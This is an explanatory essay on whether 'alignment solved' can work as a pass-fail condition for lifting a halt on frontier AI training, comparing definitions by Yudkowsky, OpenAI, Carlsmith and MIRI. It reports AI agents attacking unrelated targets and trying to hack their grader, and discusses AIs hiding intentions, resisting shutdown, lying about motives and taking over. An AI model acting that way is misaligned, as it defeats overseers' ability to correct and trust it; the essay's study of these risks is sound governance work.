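# Whether "Alignment Solved" Can Serve as a Pass-Fail Condition for Frontier AI Training

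## What it means to make training wait for alignment

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers and overseers intend, even when it could get away with not doing so. Nobody yet knows how to reliably align very capable systems, and some researchers and campaigners want companies to stop building more capable ones until somebody does. Such a proposal needs a rule for when training may resume, and the obvious one is that it may resume once researchers have solved alignment.

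Suppose a government has put the largest AI training runs on hold until alignment is solved, and a company applies to start one. The company submits test results from its current models, a description of the system it wants to train next, and a plan for monitoring the run. An official must then approve or reject the application, even if the evidence suggests that alignment is "mostly" solved. The question here is whether "alignment is solved" is a condition the official can use to make that decision.

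No official has this job today. After President Trump met the heads of the big technology companies at the White House in September 2026, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the industry would keep building and police itself. So far, companies have stopped only by their own choice.

### Training, halts and how a halt ends

Developers make a modern AI system by training it. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, a little at a time, so that its outputs score better. The score measures how well the system predicts text and other data during pretraining, the long first stage, and how well it completes tasks during reinforcement learning, which comes later. Frontier training is training meant to produce systems more capable than any that exist.

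A halt is a binding stop to frontier training, by one company, one state or many. It can leave existing systems running. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggest one simple way to enforce a halt. Companies would have to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models for customers), leaving none for training. They see this as a stopgap until regulators have rules under which training can resume.

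"Pacing", a word that spread through the industry in the summer of 2026, usually means something milder than making training wait for alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses it to mean slower progress without a halt to training. In the approach he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

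Some halts end on a set date or when the people who imposed them decide to stop waiting. Others have a resumption condition, which is a statement of what must be true before the halt lifts. Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme with such a condition in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models, and other developers would stop too. The developer would then investigate and add safeguards, and everyone would resume once the model reached a "safety threshold".

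Alaga and Schuett thought that the threshold for resuming raised much the same problems as the threshold for stopping. They suggested setting it higher, so that resuming might require a model to pass harder and more varied tests, but they did not say where either threshold should lie. They expected the decision-maker to judge each case as a whole, under uncertainty and with some discretion. The candidates they listed for this role were the developer itself, a vote of developers, an auditor, an industry body and a regulator.

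A pass-fail condition is a resumption condition that is either met or not met, with nothing in between. It appeals largely because it seems to remove the discretion that Alaga and Schuett thought unavoidable. If the condition is clear enough, a company cannot get approval by lobbying the official, who also cannot keep adding new demands.

### Alignment, capability and misuse

Capability is what a system can do, while alignment concerns what it does with that ability when nobody forces it to behave a certain way. An incident that came to light in July 2026 shows the difference. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more skilled swarm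 with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The harm in that case would be greater because the agents were more capable, even though their alignment was no worse.

Misuse is a different danger, because a model that helps someone make a bioweapon is doing what its user wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, separates the remedies. Protection against misuse depends on the safeguards that developers add and how they test them. Keeping control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The two problems overlap, since developers also intend their models to refuse criminals. But a thief who steals a model can become its overseer,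 and an obedient model would then help the thief do harm.

A rule that makes training wait for alignment is narrower than one that makes it wait for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists alignment as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring, which catches worrying behaviour, and security, which limits what a system can reach. A badly aligned model that is closely monitored on an isolated computer may do no harm for a long time, but an official applying an alignment condition would still have to refuse the next training run.

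The hardest part of the definition is its last clause, about what a system does when it could misbehave undetected. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what it would do then if the system can tell it is being tested. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, complained that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

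### A graded property and a yes-or-no decision

Alignment seems to come in degrees. If one system deceived its users in one task out of a hundred and another in one out of a million, most people would call the second better aligned, though not perfectly aligned. A decision to start a training run, however, is yes or no. This mismatch alone does not rule out a pass-fail condition, because institutions routinely draw sharp lines across graded properties. A driving examiner passes one learner and fails another who made one more mistake, though nobody believes that the extra mistake separates safe drivers from dangerous ones. Drug regulators similarly approve a medicine with known side effects when they judge that its benefits are large enough and the trials good enough.

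Where the line should go depends on the cost of the two possible errors. A false pass is the approval of a system that is not safe. A false fail is the refusal of one that is. Let *p* be the official's probability that the proposed system is unsafe, *D* the damage from a false pass and *L* the loss from a false fail. Approval has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Approval is the better choice when

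*p* < *L* / (*L* + *D*).

If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false fail, the official should approve only when *p* is below 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, *p* should be below 0.1%. The formula turns a degree of belief into a yes or a no, but the system itself need not change in any special way at 1%. Two officials who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether to approve the run, because they weigh the two errors differently.

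A government could also fix the limit in advance. A risk budget is the largest probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker will accept over a stated period. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a law requiring each company to run less than a 1% existential risk per month, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The period matters because a company that stayed at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year and about 45% over five years.

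The official cannot observe *p* directly and has only evidence about it. The strength of that evidence is called assurance. Assurance is distinct from safety, since a model could be perfectly safe without anyone being able to show it. The evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe enough in a given use. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal form of regulation would probably have independent assessors estimate risk from safety cases. They also concede that such estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or ill-meaning government could abuse them.

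Licensing authorities have some advantages over this official. They have records of millions of earlier drivers, so they can check whether people who pass the driving test go on to crash, and change the test if too many do. A bad driver who passes does limited harm and can lose the licence afterwards. Learners do drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, but police and insurers deal with much of the bad driving that follows. A sufficiently capable AI system that wrongly passed might do irreversible harm, leaving no chance to correct the test.

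Timing makes the problem worse. Driving examiners and drug regulators can base their decisions on tests of the actual driver or drug, but an official who rules on a training run is judging a system that does not exist yet. The official has to rely on evidence from smaller or earlier systems, and needs some reason to think the next one will resemble them. A pass-fail condition for alignment therefore needs both a sensible threshold and someone who can tell whether a future system will meet it.

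### Why the question is live in late 2026

In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until, among other things, scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Nine months later, people inside AI companies addressed the speed of AI development.

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."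 The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and they numbered 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* estimated from an early tally and LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.

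The signers agreed that the world should have a way to slow AI development, which is surprising among competitors. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Their statement does not contain the word "alignment" or set any condition for ending a slowdown, so it gives the official in the example no instructions.

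People who welcomed the letter wanted quite different things for the missing part. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed it while saying that alignment is not an issue "you solve once". Fearing false fails, viemccoy also promised to fight "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who criticized the letter as too mild, was concerned about false passes. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of disaster was 2–20% or 90%.

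Since August, some companies have delayed their own training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, its first such step over safety according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait for more evidence of alignment. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic's delay has both a date and a standard, so if the standard has not been met by January, the company will have to decide whether to start pretraining anyway or wait longer.

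### Three answers

People disagree about what the official should require before ending a halt. Some favour a full-solution condition, which keeps frontier training off until researchers have solved alignment for superintelligence. Others favour a next-step condition, which requires only that alignment be good enough for the next limited increase in capability, with the official judging again before the following increase. Still others would drop the test and have governments either limit the pace of progress or weigh the timing of each advance against the losses from delay.

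Some of the disagreement is about whether alignment can be fully solved or only improved by degrees. Researchers could fully solve it if there is a point past which a system stays aligned as it grows more capable. Otherwise, someone has to choose a threshold for how aligned is enough, and may need to raise it as systems become more capable and each failure does more harm.

People disagree just as sharply about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping with the research. It is also unclear how much of that research anyone could do during a halt, because the more capable systems that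 most need studying would not exist yet. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress, which lets the same computing power produce a more capable system, may continue, so the first training run after a long halt could be a bigger jump in capability than the one the halt prevented.

The official who has to judge whether alignment is solved could break the question into a checklist of research problems. This might make the job manageable, or it might lead the official to tick every item for a system that is still unsafe. Even if some future system does meet the condition, the condition will be of little help if nobody can tell that system from one that only appears to meet it.

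## What "alignment solved" could mean

An official told to wait until alignment is solved would need to know what counts as solving it, and researchers have given very different definitions. A system with a 40% chance of killing more than a billion people could qualify under the loosest definition, while the strictest requires that humanity be permanently safe from rogue AI.

### Yudkowsky's minimal bar

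The loosest standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept a powerful AI that carried out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He wanted to show that his pessimism did not depend on asking for too much, so he did not require proof, certainty or an AI that shares human values exactly.

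The bar is higher than it looks because a "pivotal" task must be big enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He uses it to show how much power the task takes, not as a recommendation. An AI too weak to hurt anyone does not meet the bar, because a less careful developer would soon build a dangerous one.

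Yudkowsky also wanted "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI would not kill everyone. This is hard to reconcile with the line about survivors, since people could gamble recklessly and survive without ever having had such cause. An official has to decide before anyone knows who survives, so only the demand for justified belief is useful to them.

Yudkowsky could set such a low bar because he thought almost all of the difficulty was in getting from certain death to anything less, and that getting the risk below 5% would then take only slightly more effort. Someone who thinks the hard part is getting from 40% to 1% would not want to use this bar to issue permits. Yudkowsky did not propose doing so, and MIRI has separate conditions for lifting a halt.

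### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years." The team's goal was to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, even though humans could not reliably supervise them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured at that point.

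The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human at alignment research and hand most of this work over to it. The team would then use vast computing power to have this AI align more capable systems step by step. To check the AI researcher, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

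OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem included providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community" that it had been solved. OpenAI therefore could not simply declare the problem solved, although it did not say how many researchers it had to convince, or which ones. The *Statement on Superintelligence* later relied on broad scientific agreement in much the same way.

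The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to one of them, OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year until a large allocation in the last. Although the pledge gave an exact percentage, the team could not tell how much computing power it was due in any given year.

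The four years run out in July 2027. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is optimistic, but *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) still describes aligning superintelligence as an unsolved problem. Anthropic tests its models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges what happened. The results improved a lot during 2025. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

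OpenAI's leaders do not think the problem is solved either. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the same month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

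Leike has also settled on a nearer goal, which is to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Leike argues that researchers would then not need to align superintelligence themselves. Building such a model was the first half of the 2023 plan.

### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the most careful definition. Carlsmith (2024), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, counts the problem as solved when people have done four things:

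1. They have avoided "a bad form of AI takeover", meaning one flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of the people who design and use AI.
2. They have built superintelligent AI agents of the dangerous kind, which understand their situation and make long-term plans.
3. They have gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as an end to disease.
4. They can get a significant portion of those benefits from the agents themselves.

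Carlsmith restated this in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) as four conditions: Safety, Creation, Benefits and Elicitation. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control". An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its motives. Humans lose control when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. Power that people hand over voluntarily does not count as lost, and an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world is not rogue if it does what the cult intended. Benefits requires only access, so the condition is met even if people who could use AI to cure cancer choose not to. Elicitation requires that people can safely draw on the agents' main beneficial capabilities. This is stricter than the version in the notes, which required only a significant portion of the benefits.

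None of this requires an AI to share human values. In the 2024 notes, people could solve the problem by keeping a superintelligence under control and getting useful work out of it. Such a system might misbehave as soon as it could get away with it, so most people would not call it aligned. An official would have to decide whether this kind of control is enough.

Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it and handling it, which also count as not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, as everyone is doing now and would continue to do under a halt. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely use the agents' main abilities. For instance, they might trust a superintelligence only with mathematics. Avoiding or handling the problem may mean giving up benefits, which Carlsmith would accept if necessary. The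 loss may be small, though, because large numbers of fast AI agents only somewhat smarter than humans might provide many of the same benefits.

The definition deliberately leaves out three stronger standards. "Safety at all scales" would require people to be able to build even the most powerful AI agents physically possible without losing control. Carlsmith does not adopt it because a first superintelligence could help with that later, and if it could not find a safe way to go further, humans would not have found one either. "Permanent safety" would rule out loss of control forever, which Carlsmith thinks is an attempt to control the future too tightly. "Complete alignment" would require AIs that fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection. People might need this if nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence, but Carlsmith does not assume that would be the case.

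The definition does not require even that the next few decades be safe. One company could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while another company's rogue AI was already loose and about to take over. Carlsmith says that solving the problem is not enough to prevent a loss of control. An official who used the definition as the condition for resuming training would therefore need other rules for less careful developers and for the next generation of systems.

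### Four things to settle

Anyone who defines "solved" has to settle which systems the word covers, which failures count, how sure people must be and how long the safety must last. The definitions differ on all four questions, and some don't answer every one.

| Definition | Which systems | Which failures | How sure | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's minimal bar | An AI able to do a pivotal task | More than a billion deaths | Justified belief that the chance is below 50% | Through the task, which should stop others from building a deadly AI |
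| OpenAI's 2023 goal | AI much smarter than humans | Not following human intent, including going rogue | Enough to convince the research community | Not stated |
| Carlsmith's definition | Superintelligent agents that someone has built | Rogue AIs becoming dominant | No knowledge needed; it only has to be true | Until people have safe access to the benefits |
| Permanent safety | Any AI that anyone builds | Rogue AIs becoming dominant | Not stated | For ever |
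| Leike's nearer goal | An AI as good as human alignment researchers | Alignment research that people cannot trust | More trust than researchers have in themselves | Not stated |

Some of the current argument over whether alignment is nearly solved is about which systems the word covers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Leike and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, reply that the hard part begins with systems smarter than humans, which nobody has yet had to oversee. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of an internal Anthropic document, nevertheless describes most of today's models as "pretty well aligned".

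The required level of confidence matters just as much. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, recently cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. The new estimate is well below Yudkowsky's 50%. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies must make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

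### A condition that only training could meet

Carlsmith's definition has another problem as a condition for resuming training, because it requires that superintelligent agents already exist and be in safe use. A worldwide halt would forbid anyone from training such agents until alignment was solved, so the condition could never be met. An official who applied the definition literally would have to refuse every application, however good the science became, and a supposedly temporary halt would be permanent.

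If only one company or country had stopped training, a rival that continued could meet the condition by building a superintelligence and using it safely. The halt would then end after the race it was meant to prevent was already over.

The circularity is not Carlsmith's fault, since he set out to describe success, not to write a rule for permits. Yudkowsky's standard avoids the circularity because it concerns what people have good reason to expect from a system before they run it. OpenAI's 2023 goal also avoids it in principle, since evidence from weaker systems might convince researchers. In practice, OpenAI's plan relied on a human-level AI researcher that nobody had built in 2023, so a halt that year could have made the plan impossible.

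The natural fix is to count alignment as solved once researchers *know how to* build superintelligent agents that stay under control and whose main abilities people can safely use, even if nobody has built one. An engineer can know how to build a bridge longer than any in existence, because shorter bridges have tested the theory behind it.

But the repair changes how sure people must be. Carlsmith wrote in the 2024 notes that "strictly speaking, no verification is necessary", because what matters is that the AI is in fact safe and useful. A company could therefore meet the original definition by luck. The repaired version requires know-how, which has to rest on evidence, and all of that evidence has to come from systems weaker than the ones in question.

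To call alignment solved, researchers would need a method described well enough for others to use, and good results from it on existing systems. Outsiders should have tried hard to make those systems misbehave, and tests on deliberately misaligned models should show that the checks for misbehavior work. The results should hold up as systems become more capable, preferably with researchers predicting how each new system will behave. Researchers would also need to explain why the method works and why it should keep working for a superintelligence.

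Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could complete this last step. Researchers have to train and test their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so, because a failure there would leave nobody to try again. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems. For example, an AI might have to be quite capable before it could pretend to be aligned to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky accepts that trying to provoke such problems early and practising on them would help, but only to the extent that researchers foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them and find remedies that still work later.

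Knowing how to align a system also does not ensure that anyone will do it. Leike warns that "knowing how to do it is not enough to win", because the models must actually be aligned. A company in a hurry might skip the expensive parts of a method that works. The official would need to check both that the method existed and that the applicant was using it on the training run in question.

### A worked example

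Suppose researchers discover a method that makes AI systems reliable at capability levels up to that of a human expert. Testers spend a year trying to get these systems to misbehave, including when the systems appear to believe nobody is watching, and find nothing serious. Nobody has tried the method on more capable systems.

The method probably meets Leike's nearer goal, because the systems could do alignment research as well as people. But testers may not be able to judge the systems' reliability in research, where good work is often hard to tell from bad. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" and counts automated alignment research among them.

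OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment remains unmet. The method would produce the AI researcher called for in the first half of OpenAI's plan, but a year of tests on expert-level systems would probably not convince the research community that systems much smarter than people are aligned. For the same reason, the method would not establish permanent safety.

It also fails Carlsmith's original definition, since nobody has built a superintelligence, and it fails the repaired version unless someone can explain why it should keep working beyond the expert level. Even so, the outcome might be good by Carlsmith's standards. If millions of reliable expert-level systems could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, people would have those benefits safely without having solved the problem. The official would then have less reason to end the halt.

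Whether the method clears Yudkowsky's bar depends on a guess about whether it would work on a stronger system than any in the tests, because Yudkowsky thinks that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do a pivotal task. Suppose the official has good reason to be 60% confident that it would work, and expects billions of deaths if it does not. The chance of disaster is then 40%, and the system passes. If the risk budget for the run were 1%, the official would have to refuse the same system until that confidence reached 99%.

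## The case for requiring a full solution first

People who want a halt to last until alignment is solved for superintelligence mostly rely on one argument, which is that developers will get only one chance to align an AI that could take over the world. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put it to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide the future into a Before, when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an After, when at least one is. The argument goes like this:

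1. Researchers can safely test alignment methods only on systems that could not take over.
2. If progress continues, the methods must eventually work on a system that could.
3. The two situations differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.
4. Nobody can repair a failure in the second situation.
5. Partial success therefore earns nothing, because a method that works on every system except the first one able to take over still leaves everyone dead.

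If this is right, the official should refuse every application until researchers can show that their methods will work on the first real try. A good record on existing systems would not be enough.

### Tests on systems that cannot take over

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Bob could first be tested as the pretend dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. Good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the job.

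Yudkowsky and Soares object to testing an AI by tricking it into thinking it could take over. They argue that an AI gullible enough to believe this is not the AI that matters, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one. Researchers with a good theory of how AI minds work could instead try to predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity to take over, but they would have to stake everything on the theory before anyone had tested it in that situation.

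In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test this behaviour directly. He is more hopeful about indirect evidence from experiments on how AI systems behave and from tools for looking inside them, especially if AI systems do much of the work.

Some critics question whether any system will be able to take over. A review in Lawfare lists this among three questions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also dislikes treating takeover as a single event, since AI will overtake people at hacking and biology at different times. But in the discussion under his post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak accepted that AI models will probably become part of the world's infrastructure if progress continues.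 He thought that if they all turned malicious at once, the damage could quite possibly reach the level of extinction.

People disagree more about whether the two situations differ in ways that matter. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, pointed out in the same discussion that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new setting alone does not show that a method will fail. Another commenter replied that an AI able to take over has a reason to turn on people, which a weaker AI mostly lacks.

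That is a better reason for worry than novelty alone, but it applies only to a system with aims its developers would forbid, because any other system would have no reason to use the opportunity. So the argument depends on how often training produces such aims without anyone noticing, and on whether new ones appear as a system grows more capable.

### Whether failures would come gradually

Barak mainly objects that capability rises continuously, so people will have many chances to learn. In his version of the story, Bob starts as an intern, becomes a manager, then perhaps the mayor of a town, and later governs a province. If Bob had bad intentions, he would have to hide them perfectly through all those jobs while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects harmful failures to grow well before any could kill everyone. He allows that people might explain the failures away, but then they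 would have "had many shots and missed them all."

Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress does not remove the gap. At some point people still move from failures they can study to one that would kill them, and what they learned from the earlier failures has to be enough to prevent it.

Ryan Greenblatt described how gradual progress might fail to help. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their intentions once they reach capability level *X*, but can take over only at a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers could catch and study deceptive systems only below *X*, and their methods would have to keep working all the way to *Y*. The systems they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding. Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and thought researchers could probably study the problem in advance. Barak agreed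 that deception is among the hardest things to study, but still expected useful lessons from current models.

A commenter in the same discussion illustrated a gradual path with a hypothetical AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it believes the chance is 23%. Until day 23 it looks harmless. A careful company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18. That attempt would still have an 18% chance of succeeding, and if it failed, the company would have caught one AI without necessarily knowing how to fix the next. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a smooth rise in capability can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

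Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous. He said people would have several opportunities to learn if several AI systems schemed against their developers, seized a data centre and got caught before any system could succeed, but he thinks progress will be too fast for that. He also warned that tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so models may look better with each generation while the kinds that nobody can test for get worse.

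The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the kind of limited, visible failure that Barak predicted. It makes an unrecoverable first serious misbehaviour less likely. It is weaker evidence against Greenblatt's scenario, because people mostly learn about systems that fail to hide what they are doing.

### One failure and partial success

Barak doubts that every misaligned system would escape notice. There will be many copies of each model and several companies making models, so some would probably be caught even if all the systems judged their chances well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a plan to have several superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time.

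MIRI's draft treaty also treats a single failure as unacceptable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and modelled much of it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but a superintelligence breakout, according to the full draft, "cannot be allowed to happen even once."

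Even if all this is right, partial success can still be valuable. The outcome may be all or nothing, but partial success can raise the chance of a good one. A method with a 90% chance of working on the first dangerous system is far better than one with a 10% chance, although most people would consider neither good enough. The argument does show that success with weak systems should not make the official very confident about strong ones. Since a false pass could kill everyone, this supports a very strict limit on the probability of disaster, which is still a matter of degree.

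Such a limit could justify a halt even if disaster were unlikely. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable and that preventing superintelligence is the only acceptable response. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, said he knew nobody who both put the risk at 10% and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, so it does not quite fit that description. But its case for a halt would still hold if the risk were much lower, as long as no less drastic measure could reduce it enough.

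### What the proposals require

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans superintelligence, limits the computing power used in training and restricts some AI research. It does not contain a fixed test for ending the ban. Scher and colleagues offer four conditions that leaders might use, while leaving the details open:

- a strong alignment research field that has successfully solved alignment-related problems for years
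- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

They add that leaders may also want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and international instability, so solving alignment would not be enough to end the halt. Once the halt ended, a cautious international project would build frontier AI.

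The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because this definition depends only on capability, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be illegal, and governments would presumably have to amend the treaty to allow one. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would review the treaty every three years, and an amendment needs consensus on an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the ban in place after the other thought alignment was solved. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the coalition could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

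The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Most scientists would have to agree that the development "will be done safely and controllably," and the public would have to strongly support it. The word "will" makes the scientific condition stricter than it may look, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that the companies building superintelligence would use it.

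Public support is a separate condition from safety, since people could reasonably refuse even a safe superintelligence to keep their jobs or their say over the future. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports polling by the statement's organizers, in which 64% agreed with the proposed prohibition and 5% supported the status quo.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes allowing the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if "their safety can be guaranteed." It accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that nobody should ever train such systems if so. Even if researchers learned to build them safely, PauseAI would still require strong democratic control, because it thinks superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control.

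### Conditions that come in degrees

Few of these conditions are simply met or not met. The official would have to decide how many years of success make a track record, how many dissenting scientists a broad consensus can include, and how much public support counts as strong. Whether a monitored project exists is closer to a yes-or-no question than whether it proceeds with "due caution." Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fall, and if PauseAI means "guarantee" literally, training may never resume. If it means something like the confidence people have in bridges, somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough.

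A government could turn the conditions into a clear rule for the official, for example by requiring 90% of a named panel of scientists to agree. But somebody would still have to choose the panel and the percentage.

The argument for a single critical try also casts doubt on some of MIRI's own conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that aliens promise Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws of motion, which predict very accurately wherever they can be tested, and ask permission to launch. The laws break down near the speed of light, and the only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. The scientists would have a long record of success and probably a broad consensus, but the right decision would still be to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares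 doubt that a realistic regulator would know to do so. This is partly why they have little hope for an international coalition and think humanity should "back off from the problem entirely."

Some supporters of a halt have suggested more concrete tests. When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations, one commenter asked companies to show near-zero failure rates on alignment-related tasks that their models can already do well. As an alternative, the commenter suggested a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. An official could check a failure rate fairly easily. But the commenter said that neither result would probably change their overall view, and another warned that researchers who try to drive failure rates to zero may mistake lower rates for progress on the underlying problem. Passing either test would be a condition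 for considering an application and would not show that alignment was solved.

### How long the halt should last

MIRI responds to the vagueness by saying that a halt should last as long as the problem requires, and that nobody knows how long that is. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would lift the halt once humanity has "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe," which could take "years, decades, or centuries." They wrote that the field still lacked even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems with confidence, so a detailed exit test written now might measure the wrong things.

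Other estimates of the difficulty are lower. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares the effort required with past engineering projects. Its guess is that AI safety is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and that perhaps 10–20% of the work is done. Even on this view, researchers are not on track to finish before superintelligence arrives.

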